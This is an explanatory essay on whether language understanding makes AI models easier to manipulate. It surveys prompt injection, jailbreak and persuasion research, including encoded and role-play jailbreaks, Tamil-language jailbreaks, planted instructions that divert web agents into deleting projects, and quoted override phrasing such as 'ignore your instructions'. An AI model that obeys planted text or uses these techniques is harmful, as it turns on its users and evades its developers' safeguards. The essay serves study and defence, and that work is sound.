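# Does better language understanding make AI models easier to manipulate?

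## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. It computes which token is likely to come next, given the text so far, then adds that token and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Many people now use them as agents, with software that lets the model open web pages, read a mailbox or buy things, and returns the results to it as more text. An agent therefore reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of the people who wrote that text want the agent to act on their behalf.

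It is not obvious whether a better grasp of language helps a model against those people. A hint can mislead a model only if the model detects it. The model may then follow the hint, or it may also recognize that a stranger's web page has no authority to direct it.

### One stream of text

When someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, the software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the emails into one sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explained in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that the model therefore cannot tell which parts came from which source, and often mistakes a sentence in an email for an order from the user.

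This can go wrong without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told Microsoft's Phi-3-medium to act as an email client and never to answer requests inside the emails. One email was a friendly note about a team event, with a request to reply confirming receipt. The model was only supposed to summarise the note, but it sent the confirmation.

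Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the surname box of a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which reserve a slot for the surname. The database engine treats anything in that slot as data, even if it looks like a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of that slot. The model only ever predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection mostly has.

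Developers label the parts of a model's input by wrapping the user's words in one tag and a web page in another, and they train models to give some tags more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model took a passage to come from. They used the same training passages under every tag, so only the tag could make a difference. On new text, though, the classifiers responded to style, and a web page passage that sounded like a user registered as the user despite its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% among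 the attempts that caused the least of this confusion to 70% among those that caused the most.

### Kinds of attack

A hypothetical public library has an AI assistant on its website. The assistant recommends books and renews loans, and the library has trained it to refuse to reveal the endings of novels.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it works for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, as when a visitor tells the assistant to drop the library's instructions and discuss only football. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for its task. For example, a publisher might add a line to a book's catalogue entry telling any AI system to recommend that title first. The line takes effect when a visitor asks for a good book on roses. NIST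 (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction, based on whether the attacker is the system's main user or a third party, and notes that in the indirect case the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the term only for attacks by third parties, so two organisations that report on "prompt injection" may be counting different things.

A jailbreak is a user's request phrased so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. For example, if a model has been trained not to reveal who a murderer is, a user might ask it to draft a letter to the murderer's mother, with the surname on the envelope.

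A persuasion-based attack relies on reasons, authority, emotion or social pressure, in ordinary language. For example, a library member who wants a fourth renewal, which the rules forbid, explains that she teaches thirty children who are halfway through the book, and that any decent librarian would make an exception. Everything she says may be true. Social engineering means getting a person or an AI to do harm by deceiving them about the situation, as when the member falsely claims that the head librarian approved the renewal yesterday.

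These terms overlap, because some describe where the text comes from and others how it works on the reader. The publisher could have written a false notice in the catalogue that the library had chosen the book as its title of the month, which would be indirect prompt injection and social engineering at once. (OpenAI classes all prompt injection as a type of social engineering.)

### Commands and plausible messages

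The crudest planted text is an override, such as "ignore your instructions" followed by a new order. A model can obey it if it can recognise an order and carry it out, even if it can't tell who is speaking or what the user wanted. David C gives the example of a job applicant's CV containing a hidden instruction for a screening system to approve the applicant. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models often followed bare instructions of this kind when they were added to a Wikipedia article, and models have become less vulnerable to them as they have become smarter.

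Other planted text never looks like a command. Suppose an agent is booking a meeting room, and one email in the thread mentions that the painters are on the third floor this week and that everybody now books through Dana's form. The attack works only if the model infers that the remark is relevant to its task, that "everybody" includes its user, and that it should therefore use the form. A model that misses any of this books the room as usual and avoids the attack only because it didn't fully understand the email. Detecting the attack takes more understanding still, because the model would have to consider who Dana is and why a change in company procedure appears in a passing remark.

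Such text is hard to filter because, as *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) observes, it often consists of harmless sentences that become malicious only in the context of the model's task. OpenAI compares detecting it to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Detecting an attack also does not show that it worked, since the model has to understand, accept and act on a message before the message does damage. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that automatic detectors may pick up an attack's wording, or even the model's internal recognition of it, without showing that the attack controls the answer.

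### Likelihood, exposure and harm

People who ask whether a new model is "easier to manipulate" may be asking about the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the number of attempts made, or the damage a successful attempt does. Expected harm is the product of these three quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

In an invented example, an old assistant follows 10 in every 100 planted instructions and meets 20 of them in a year, so 2 attacks succeed. Its successor follows only 1 in 100. But because it works well, people give it access to their inboxes and browsers, where it meets 2,000 planted instructions in a year, and 20 attacks succeed. Each of these also puts a bank account at risk, whereas the worst outcome before was poor reading recommendations. The users are worse off, even though the successor is ten times less likely to follow any given planted instruction.

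Exposure depends on what the system reads and how many attackers try to manipulate it. OpenAI conceded that agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, it had written that attackers were not yet using prompt injection in significant numbers. Harm depends on what the system can do. OpenAI says an attacker needs both a "source", a way to get text in front of the model, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outsider. David C suggests estimating the worst case by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

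A designer can limit the sinks without changing the model. Whether understanding makes a model more or less manipulable is a question about the chance that each attempt succeeds. Understanding affects the other two quantities indirectly, because people give models that understand more both more to read and more power.

### What stands in for understanding

Researchers have no direct measure of understanding, so they use substitutes. The simplest is model size, the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models do better on most tests, so much so that the separate "abilities" existing methods extract from benchmark scores often turn out to be little more than model size (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

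Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than language understanding, so comparing models by size can mislead, as a result from Zverev and colleagues shows. They inserted a short unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called, into text that a model was only supposed to process. Among the cases where the model answered the question when given it as a proper instruction, they measured how often it ignored the same question in the text. The two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B scored 73% and the larger Gemma-7B 57%, while GPT-3.5 scored 57% and GPT-4 only 21%. Zverev and colleagues guessed that small models struggle to do two tasks at once and drop the second, which could explain the pattern without better understanding making models easier to manipulate. The ranking also depended on the prompt. A better-worded one raised GPT-4's score to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to write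 the test and may have had an advantage.

Ye and colleagues tested newer models and found that ordinary planted commands to an agent succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI open-weight models tested, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Planted text that imitated the style of a trusted source raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% across the models.

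Benchmark scores are a better substitute than size, and "capability" in this literature usually means what they measure, which is how well a model does ordinary tasks. But the scores may lack construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A model may have seen the questions in training. Kearns also points to studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents models that answer the key questions about a concept correctly without having grasped it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that models do abstract from meaning, but reports that models with strong scores elsewhere had difficulty with its tasks in invented languages, and attributes the discrepancy to the older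 benchmarks. GPT-4, for instance, had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell that a remark about painters implies a change of booking form, which is the kind of understanding at issue here.

The third substitute is reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may generate to think before it answers or acts. Its advantage is that experimenters can vary it within a single model, keeping size and training fixed. But it measures time to think, which doesn't always improve understanding. A model that has misread the situation can use the extra text to build on its mistake, and a model that reads it correctly at once gains little.

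### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under a stated test. The choice of test matters a good deal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published rates are instead the share of goals achieved, where a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts at it works.

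One comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a model from 2023, gave 89% for one and 31% for the other. The method with 31% had a single output per goal to succeed with. The method with 89% had 392 outputs per goal and needed only the most promising of them to work. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

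and for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ that comes to 98%. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 looks almost unstoppable.

Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreaks, to a small Llama 2 model. They tried each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's answers turned up, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The study that had supplied the requests reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, but it used a different judge, so the figures are not exactly comparable. These percentages should not be applied to current models, though repeated tries still give more chances of a success with any model whose answers vary. Persistence and skill also still make a difference on newer systems. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human attackers routinely reached 100% success against models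 with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

The goals also differ between tests, and some hardly count as attacks. One of those 160 supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten in the political category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

A person, or more often another language model, then has to judge whether each attempt worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attempts on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are nonetheless 60% and 46%, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system and successes for failures on the second.

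An attack success rate of 5% in one test and 50% in another does not show which model is easier to manipulate. A fair comparison needs the same goals, the same number of tries and the same rule for success, and a check that the judge errs equally often, and in the same direction, on both models.

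## Why understanding could raise or lower the risk

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people. In *Personality and susceptibility to social influence* (1968), the social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into receiving a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then yielding to it. Intelligence makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to yield, because they follow the argument better but also think of more objections. People of average intelligence may therefore be the easiest to influence, because they understand the message but have no answer to it.

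In a simple model of persuasion, the most susceptible level of ability depends on how hard the message is to understand. Suppose that a reader's ability $q$ runs from 0 to 1, that the reader understands a message with probability $q$, and that a reader who understands it is persuaded with probability $1-q$. The chance of persuasion is then $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1/2$. If the message is harder, so that the chance of understanding it is only $q^2$, the peak moves up to $q = 2/3$. If the message is so simple that everyone understands it, the chance of persuasion falls steadily as ability rises.

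In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's account with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. They found that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, but that more intelligent people were harder to influence. McGuire's account predicts this result for intelligence when nearly everyone can follow the message. Still, the idea that people of moderate intelligence are the easiest to influence has more support from theory than from data.

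Yielding also depends on how good the message is. Chaiken (1980) distinguished between working through a message's content and applying a simple rule, such as trusting whoever sounds like an expert. *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, by Briñol and Petty, reports that people who enjoy effortful thought tend to judge a message by the quality of its information. Careful thought should help protect them against a bad argument from an impressive source, but they may well accept a well-reasoned argument built on a false premise.

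### A third step for agents

An agent also has to carry out what the attacker wants. It might read the email about the painters, accept that everybody now books through Dana's form, and then fail to operate the form. The chance that an attack succeeds is therefore a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding given reception}) \times P(\text{execution given yielding})$$

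"Yielding" here means only that the model treats the message as something to act on, whether or not it holds anything like a belief. These invented numbers show how the product can rise and then fall:

| Model | Reception | Yielding | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Strong and well trained | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

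The rise comes from assuming that reception and execution improve faster than yielding declines. Between the weak and the middling model, reception triples and execution nearly doubles, while yielding falls by only a quarter. The later fall comes entirely from assuming that yielding drops from 0.60 to 0.05. If yielding had stayed at 0.60, attacks on the strong model would have had a success rate of 0.58, the highest of the three. The formula doesn't include a cause for the drop in yielding. Better understanding might cause it, or the developers might have trained the model specifically to ignore planted instructions.

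Reception and execution can't rise above 1, so improving them further can add only a limited amount of risk. For the middling model, their product is already 0.81. If yielding fell below 0.49, a more capable successor would be safer against this attack even if it understood and executed everything perfectly. But this limit applies to each attack separately. A successor may also understand messages that meant nothing to the middling model, and for those, reception starts close to zero and has much more room to rise.

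The multiplication is uncontroversial if success requires all three steps. It leaves out accidents, such as an agent clicking the attacker's button because it misread the page. Researchers need separate tests to measure each factor. The disagreement is about how yielding changes as understanding improves.

### Abilities that outrun safety training

In *Jailbroken*, a paper on jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two reasons why yielding might stay high in capable models: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

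Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An attacker can phrase a request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 requests, half from OpenAI's own safety tests and half adapted from Anthropic's. One instruction about the form of the answer got GPT-4 to respond to 22% of the requests. When they replaced the key wording with a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6%. Another set of instructions worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its meaning. These attacks needed a model that could follow the instructions, which is an ability developers try to improve. McGuire's assumption that ability reduces yielding may therefore fail for language models, because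 a model's ability is judged partly by its readiness to follow instructions.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training doesn't extend to. A model learns language from a huge, varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. If the library used only requests in ordinary English to train its assistant to withhold endings, the assistant might still reveal one to a visitor who asked in an obscure dialect it knew.

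Wei and colleagues tested this by writing requests in a standard computer encoding, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The share of the 32 requests that each model answered was:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play jailbreak | 97% | 75% | 0% |
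| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the encoded requests because it couldn't read them. In 91% of cases its reply was neither a refusal nor a relevant answer, and in the example Wei and colleagues show, it claimed not to understand. GPT-4 could read the requests and answered about a third of them. Its reception was higher, but the training that should have kept yielding low didn't cover this kind of input.

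In the role-play test, however, the more capable GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude resisted completely, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, though it also refused a harmless request put in the same form. Every model answered every request under at least one attack. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger model can have weaknesses that a weaker one lacks, but not that the stronger model is easier to manipulate overall. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because they couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, which differed in more than size.

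From these results they argued that larger models alone would solve neither problem. Competing objectives come from what developers reward in training, so a bigger model trained for the same rewards has the same conflict. Mismatched generalization might even get worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument doesn't rule out that developers could extend safety training as fast as abilities grow.

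All three models are now old, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but notes that the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, on the theory that safety training didn't cover the combination, and presents the results as confirmation. But combining attacks can also intensify the conflict between the model's objectives, so the success of a combined attack doesn't clearly favor one explanation over the other.

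The same mismatch could affect prompt injection. Developers can train a model on thousands of obvious planted commands, and it may learn to ignore those but not one phrased as a passing remark about a booking form. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that imitating a trusted source's style often worked where plain commands mostly failed.

### Asking who is speaking, and why

Better understanding could lower the risk because a reader who understands a message can also ask why somebody sent it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for doing this. People depend heavily on what others tell them, so they would lose a great deal by believing nothing, but believing everything would leave them open to deception. Vigilance lets them keep most of the benefit of learning from others while limiting the risk of being deceived.

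A speaker can be unreliable through ignorance or dishonesty. Sperber and colleagues considered dishonesty the greater problem, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly and the speaker sometimes benefits from misleading the listener. A listener can judge competence fairly mechanically, for instance by checking whether a source has been right before, but judging honesty requires some idea of what the speaker wants and how they expect the listener to act.

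That takes much the same skill as understanding a hint. An agent has to work out what the writer wants the reader to do before it can see that the remark about Dana's form is meant to change where it books the room. It can then easily ask who would gain if it complied. It might also notice that the form requires a password the old one didn't. In the formula's terms, the ability that raises reception would then also lower yielding.

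It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. People usually suffer when they trust a liar, so they have a reason to be vigilant. A model faces no consequences when an email deceives it, unless its developers penalise the mistake in training. Its training data includes many descriptions of fraud, and it may be able to explain how a suspicious email works when someone asks. But an agent that is busy booking a room may not check whether an email is honest. Experiments are needed to establish whether models discount sources with something to gain.

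Vigilance can also make an agent less useful. An agent that distrusts everything it reads can't act on a colleague's genuine email moving a meeting to Thursday. If a developer makes a model yield less often by making it suspicious of all outside text, the model may therefore score well on an attack test but be a poor assistant. The argument from vigilance predicts that better understanding helps a model tell honest emails from dishonest ones, which is more useful than general suspicion. A test can detect this ability only if it includes both kinds of email.

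### A theorem in favour of larger models

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that capacity itself protects a model. The argument concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, someone might show a model five film reviews marked "good" or "bad" and ask it to mark a sixth.

In the theorem the task is much simpler than that. Each task is a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $\beta$. The model sees $N$ examples, each consisting of random inputs $x$ and an output $y = x^\top\beta$ plus some noise, and has to predict the output for a new input. An adversary may change which tasks the model is likely to meet, by up to a distance $\rho$, which measures roughly how far the tasks have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Zhang and colleagues bound the error under the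 worst such change:

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{normal error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $m$ stands for capacity, measured as the width of an attention head, one of the components through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. A larger $m$ shrinks the first penalty, and more examples (a larger $N$) shrink the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest change a model can safely tolerate grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so a model with heads four times as wide can tolerate a change twice as large.

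Even under the paper's own assumptions, the conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. The second penalty doesn't contain $m$, so widening the heads can't remove it. With the paper's value of $C_2 = 1/2$, and ignoring the small last term, if the accepted extra error is $\varepsilon$, the bound covers changes only up to $\rho = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}$, however large the model is. The square-root growth can therefore hold only over a limited range of $m$. Zhang and colleagues did find it in simulations with $m$ between 4 and 1,024, where the tolerated change grew as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted $m^{0.5}$.

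A deeper problem is that the proof seems to assume the benefit of capacity rather than derive it. The argument relies on an earlier result that the best model of this kind performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line while keeping its coefficients small. Neither the ridge formula nor the lemma that limits how strongly its predictions react to a change of task contains $m$. The proof introduces the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ through its "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". But if the best model of every width performs the same regression, all of them make the same predictions, and a wider one has no advantage. Zhang and colleagues say they checked the key derivations with Lean, but that program verifies only that conclusions follow from premises.

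Real language models don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a single layer with a simplified, linear form of attention, while real models have many layers, nonlinear attention and other components between the layers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main result that no longer holds is the equivalence with ridge regression. The theorem's adversary is also quite unlike a manipulator, since it shifts a collection of numerical tasks and cannot make false claims or appeal to authority.

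The researchers tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had to classify text from a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label, and the researchers recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, given eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the share was slightly lower for the 7-billion model than for the 3-billion one, at 0.57 against 0.60.

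Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say they flipped at most half the labels, yet several of the reported shares are above one half. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong is relying on its earlier training instead of the examples. That may be useful, but it isn't the skilled learning from examples that the theorem describes. The paper also reports almost no robustness in models that did badly even without wrong labels. This follows largely from the definition, because a model that starts below 70% has failed before anyone flips a label.

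The theorem therefore implies little about persuasion or prompt injection. The Qwen results do suggest that, among small models, larger ones tend to be less easily misled by bad examples, but Zhang and colleagues leave real adversarial prompts for future work.

### Whether a weaker system can check a stronger one

If a strong model can't be trusted to resist manipulation, its developers might have a second model watch it. But if the second model is weaker, it could miss a manipulation that only the strong model understands, as Rao, Choudhury and Aditya argued in *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), which they marked as work in progress. They claimed to prove that some models can have no near-perfect jailbreak detector, and that a weaker model can never detect every jailbreak of a stronger one.

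The first proof does not rule out a near-perfect jailbreak detector. It assumes there is a most powerful model that attackers can still jailbreak. If such a detector existed for that model, its developers could add it as a filter and get a better model, contradicting the assumption. But if the filter stops every jailbreak, attackers can't jailbreak the new model, so there is no contradiction. If it lets a few through, the argument may show only that there is no most powerful jailbreakable model, just as there is no largest number below 1.

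The second proof depends on a strict definition of "stronger", under which one model must do at least as well as the other at every capability, over all possible inputs, and better at one or more. Rao and colleagues then choose something that only the stronger model does well, such as reading Tamil, and write the jailbreak to rely on it. A guard that can't read Tamil can't distinguish a harmful Tamil request from a harmless one.

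Real models seldom have this relationship. GPT-4, for instance, did worse than GPT-3.5 at ignoring planted questions under Zverev and colleagues' original prompt. A model that scores lower on a capability may also still spot attacks that use it. For example, it might write poor Tamil essays but recognise a threat in Tamil. And the theorem implies only that the weaker model will miss some attack, which would be true even of an extremely useful guard that missed one in a million.

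Rao and colleagues illustrated the argument by translating three known jailbreaks into Tamil and trying them on three models. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 23 out of 100 on a Tamil test. Tamil-Llama, the same model with extra training in Tamil, scored 51, and GPT-4o scored 88. Llama-2 understood none of the jailbreaks. Tamil-Llama understood one, and it worked. GPT-4o understood all three. It refused the one that had worked on Tamil-Llama and resisted another, but the third, which neither of the other models had understood, worked. So one jailbreak worked only on the middle model, producing McGuire's peak, and another worked only on the most capable model. Because each prompt was tried only once, the results illustrate how both patterns can happen but don't measure how often they do.

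The researchers then had each model judge whether the answers were successful jailbreaks. GPT-4o correctly judged all six answers from the two weaker models, Tamil-Llama and Llama-2, but only one of its own three. Tamil-Llama also judged one of GPT-4o's three answers correctly, and Llama-2 judged none of them correctly. This is consistent with the claim that weaker models make poor guards, although GPT-4o judged its own answers no better than Tamil-Llama did.

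Wei and colleagues had reached a similar practical conclusion from the encoded requests, since a filter that can't decode a request can't identify its content. Such a filter could still block everything it can't decode, but it would also block some harmless text. A guard can also check the agent's next action instead of the message. A program that stops payments to unknown accounts works whatever language the attack was in, though it won't stop a manipulated agent from writing a slanted summary.

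## How to tell an exploit of understanding from a simple failure

An agent that books the meeting room as usual, despite the emailed remark about Dana's form, may have missed the remark, understood and rejected it, or tried the form and failed. All three count as resistance in an attack success rate, but the risk for the agent's successor depends on which one happened. If the agent missed the remark, a successor that reads better may fall for it. If it tried the form and failed, a more skilled successor may complete the attack. If it understood and rejected the remark, neither better reading nor greater skill should make the successor less safe.

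An exploit of understanding works only if the model grasps what a message means, implies or claims, whereas a simple failure is an error that needs no such grasp. An agent sometimes does what an attacker wanted by accident, so a successful attack may be either. Researchers have several tests that help tell them apart, but each can mislead when used alone.

### Attacks that begin and attacks that finish

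In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) separately measured how often attacks start to work and how often they succeed. They set up private copies of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each agent had an easy task, such as adding a thumbs-up to a GitLab issue (a post that reports a problem). The attacker could only write posts and comments, as any stranger can, and used them to plant instructions for one of 21 harmful actions, such as deleting the user's project. Combining the 21 actions with two user tasks per site and two ways of planting the text gave 84 attacks.

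Each attack received two scores. For the first, GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. For the second, a fixed rule checked the final state of the site, for instance whether the project was gone.

| Model | Diverted | Attack finished | Finished as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
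| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |

The last column roughly estimates how often an agent that yielded went on to complete the attack. Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between the two scores "security by incompetence", because the agents often started to obey the attacker but couldn't complete the attack. Every model except o1 completed only one to three of the 84 attacks, so the differences between those models in the last column mean little. The agents also ran on different software. GPT-4o-mini was diverted in about a third of attacks on its usual software but in 54% on the kind that o1 used, where it completed none.

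Evtimov and colleagues also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in 21 attacks. In nearly half, its first step after reading the planted text served the attacker. Sometimes it then went back to the user's task, and often it clicked on something irrelevant while still reasoning toward the attacker's goal. The irrelevant clicks plainly show incompetence. The returns to the user's task are harder to interpret, because the software showed GPT-4o only the current page, and it may have lost the planted instruction when the page changed.

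Later papers that reuse WASP don't always score it the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent, even if the attacker's goal is never met. That is a cautious choice for testing a defence, but it would raise the attack success rate for o1 from 17% to 86%.

### Asking what the message means

To test whether the model understood the email, a researcher can show it the email in a new conversation, without the booking task, and ask what the writer wants readers to do. If the model can't identify the claim that bookings now go through Dana's form, that claim could hardly have misled it.

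In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did something similar with requests disguised by ciphers. They checked transcripts from three Claude models to see whether each model had decoded the request. Decoding correlated strongly with answering correctly afterwards (0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not. An attacker using those ciphers would get nothing useful from Haiku 4.5, much as the Tamil jailbreaks had no effect on Llama-2.

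A correct explanation shows only that the model can understand a message when someone draws attention to it. During the task, it may have skimmed the message or never read it. One of WASP's user tasks was to post a comment on an issue, saying that work was under way. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attack. The paper therefore changed the task so that the right comment depended on whether the description mentioned critical data loss. To choose the right comment, an agent then had to read the text around the attack, even if it ignored the attack itself.

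The wording of the question also matters, because asking whether the email contains a trick hints to the model that it might. A neutral question about the request in the email gives less of a hint.

### Removing only the manipulation

A matched control is the same task with only the manipulation removed. A researcher might replace the remark about Dana's form with an equally long one about the coffee machine. If the agent still uses Dana's form as often, perhaps because it is the first link on the booking page, the remark made no difference. The control measures the manipulation's total effect and rules out accidents, which the three-factor formula doesn't account for, but it doesn't show whether reception, yielding or execution was responsible.

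A control that differs in more than the absence of an attack can badly mislead. Evtimov and colleagues also ran their agents, without any attack, on tasks from WebArena, an older set of website tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 completed 2% of those tasks, but 56% of the user's tasks in WASP while under attack. The WebArena tasks were much harder, so the comparison shows how limited the agent's skills were, but not how the attacks affected its performance.

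Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used a more closely matched comparison to test whether a model still reasons well after a jailbreak has made it answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, keeping the same numbers and solution, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Because the strange subject matter could itself lower accuracy, they also had each problem rewritten about unicorns or magic potions, which are equally strange but harmless, and kept only the problems that the model solved in this version. Some jailbreaks got an answer to more than 99% of the forbidden problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the harmless versions, which the strange subject matter can't easily explain.

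### Ordering the action openly

To test whether the model can carry out an attacker's request, the researcher gives it the same request as a legitimate instruction from the user. If the model can't complete Dana's form when the user tells it to, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence of good judgement.

The SEP test by Zverev and colleagues, which produced the scores for unrelated questions such as the one about crows, has this comparison built in, because it puts each question once among the instructions and once in the text to be processed. Each of its 9,160 items uses a question with a one-word answer that would almost never appear otherwise, so a program only has to look for that word. The score is

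$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered as instructions but not as data}}{\text{number of questions answered as instructions}}$$

The denominator removes the most obvious failures of skill, but some remain. Suppose a model pays no attention to where a question stands and answers any question with probability $u$. Of the questions it answers as instructions, it will fail to answer a share $1-u$ as data, purely by chance. That gives an unreliable model a high score for separating instructions from data when it can't separate them at all. Zverev and colleagues report $u$ as a "utility" score, so the chance score is easy to calculate:

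| Model | Answered as instructions | Separation score | Score possible by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 36.7% | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 56.6% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4, better prompt | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 83.3% | 44.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B), retrained to ignore planted questions | 16.5% | 93.3% | 83.5% |

The last column is an upper limit, because a model that finds some questions consistently easy would score lower by chance, but it still changes how the models compare. Gemma-2B has a higher separation score than GPT-3.5, but it beats chance by only 10 points, against 36 for GPT-3.5. The retrained Llama-2 also ignores most questions from its own user, so its seemingly excellent result is misleading. GPT-4 with the better prompt is the only model in the table that both follows instructions and reliably ignores planted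 questions, though GPT-4 helped to write the test.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the protocol is still useful. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to how models process instructions and data, reports the separation score with two measures of usefulness, so readers can see whether a model ignores planted questions because it has become worse at answering questions in general.

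If a researcher openly orders a model to do something harmful, such as deleting a project or sending out a password, the model may refuse even though it knows how. The researcher could then mistake the refusal for inability. Testing a harmless action with the same steps, such as deleting an empty test project, avoids this.

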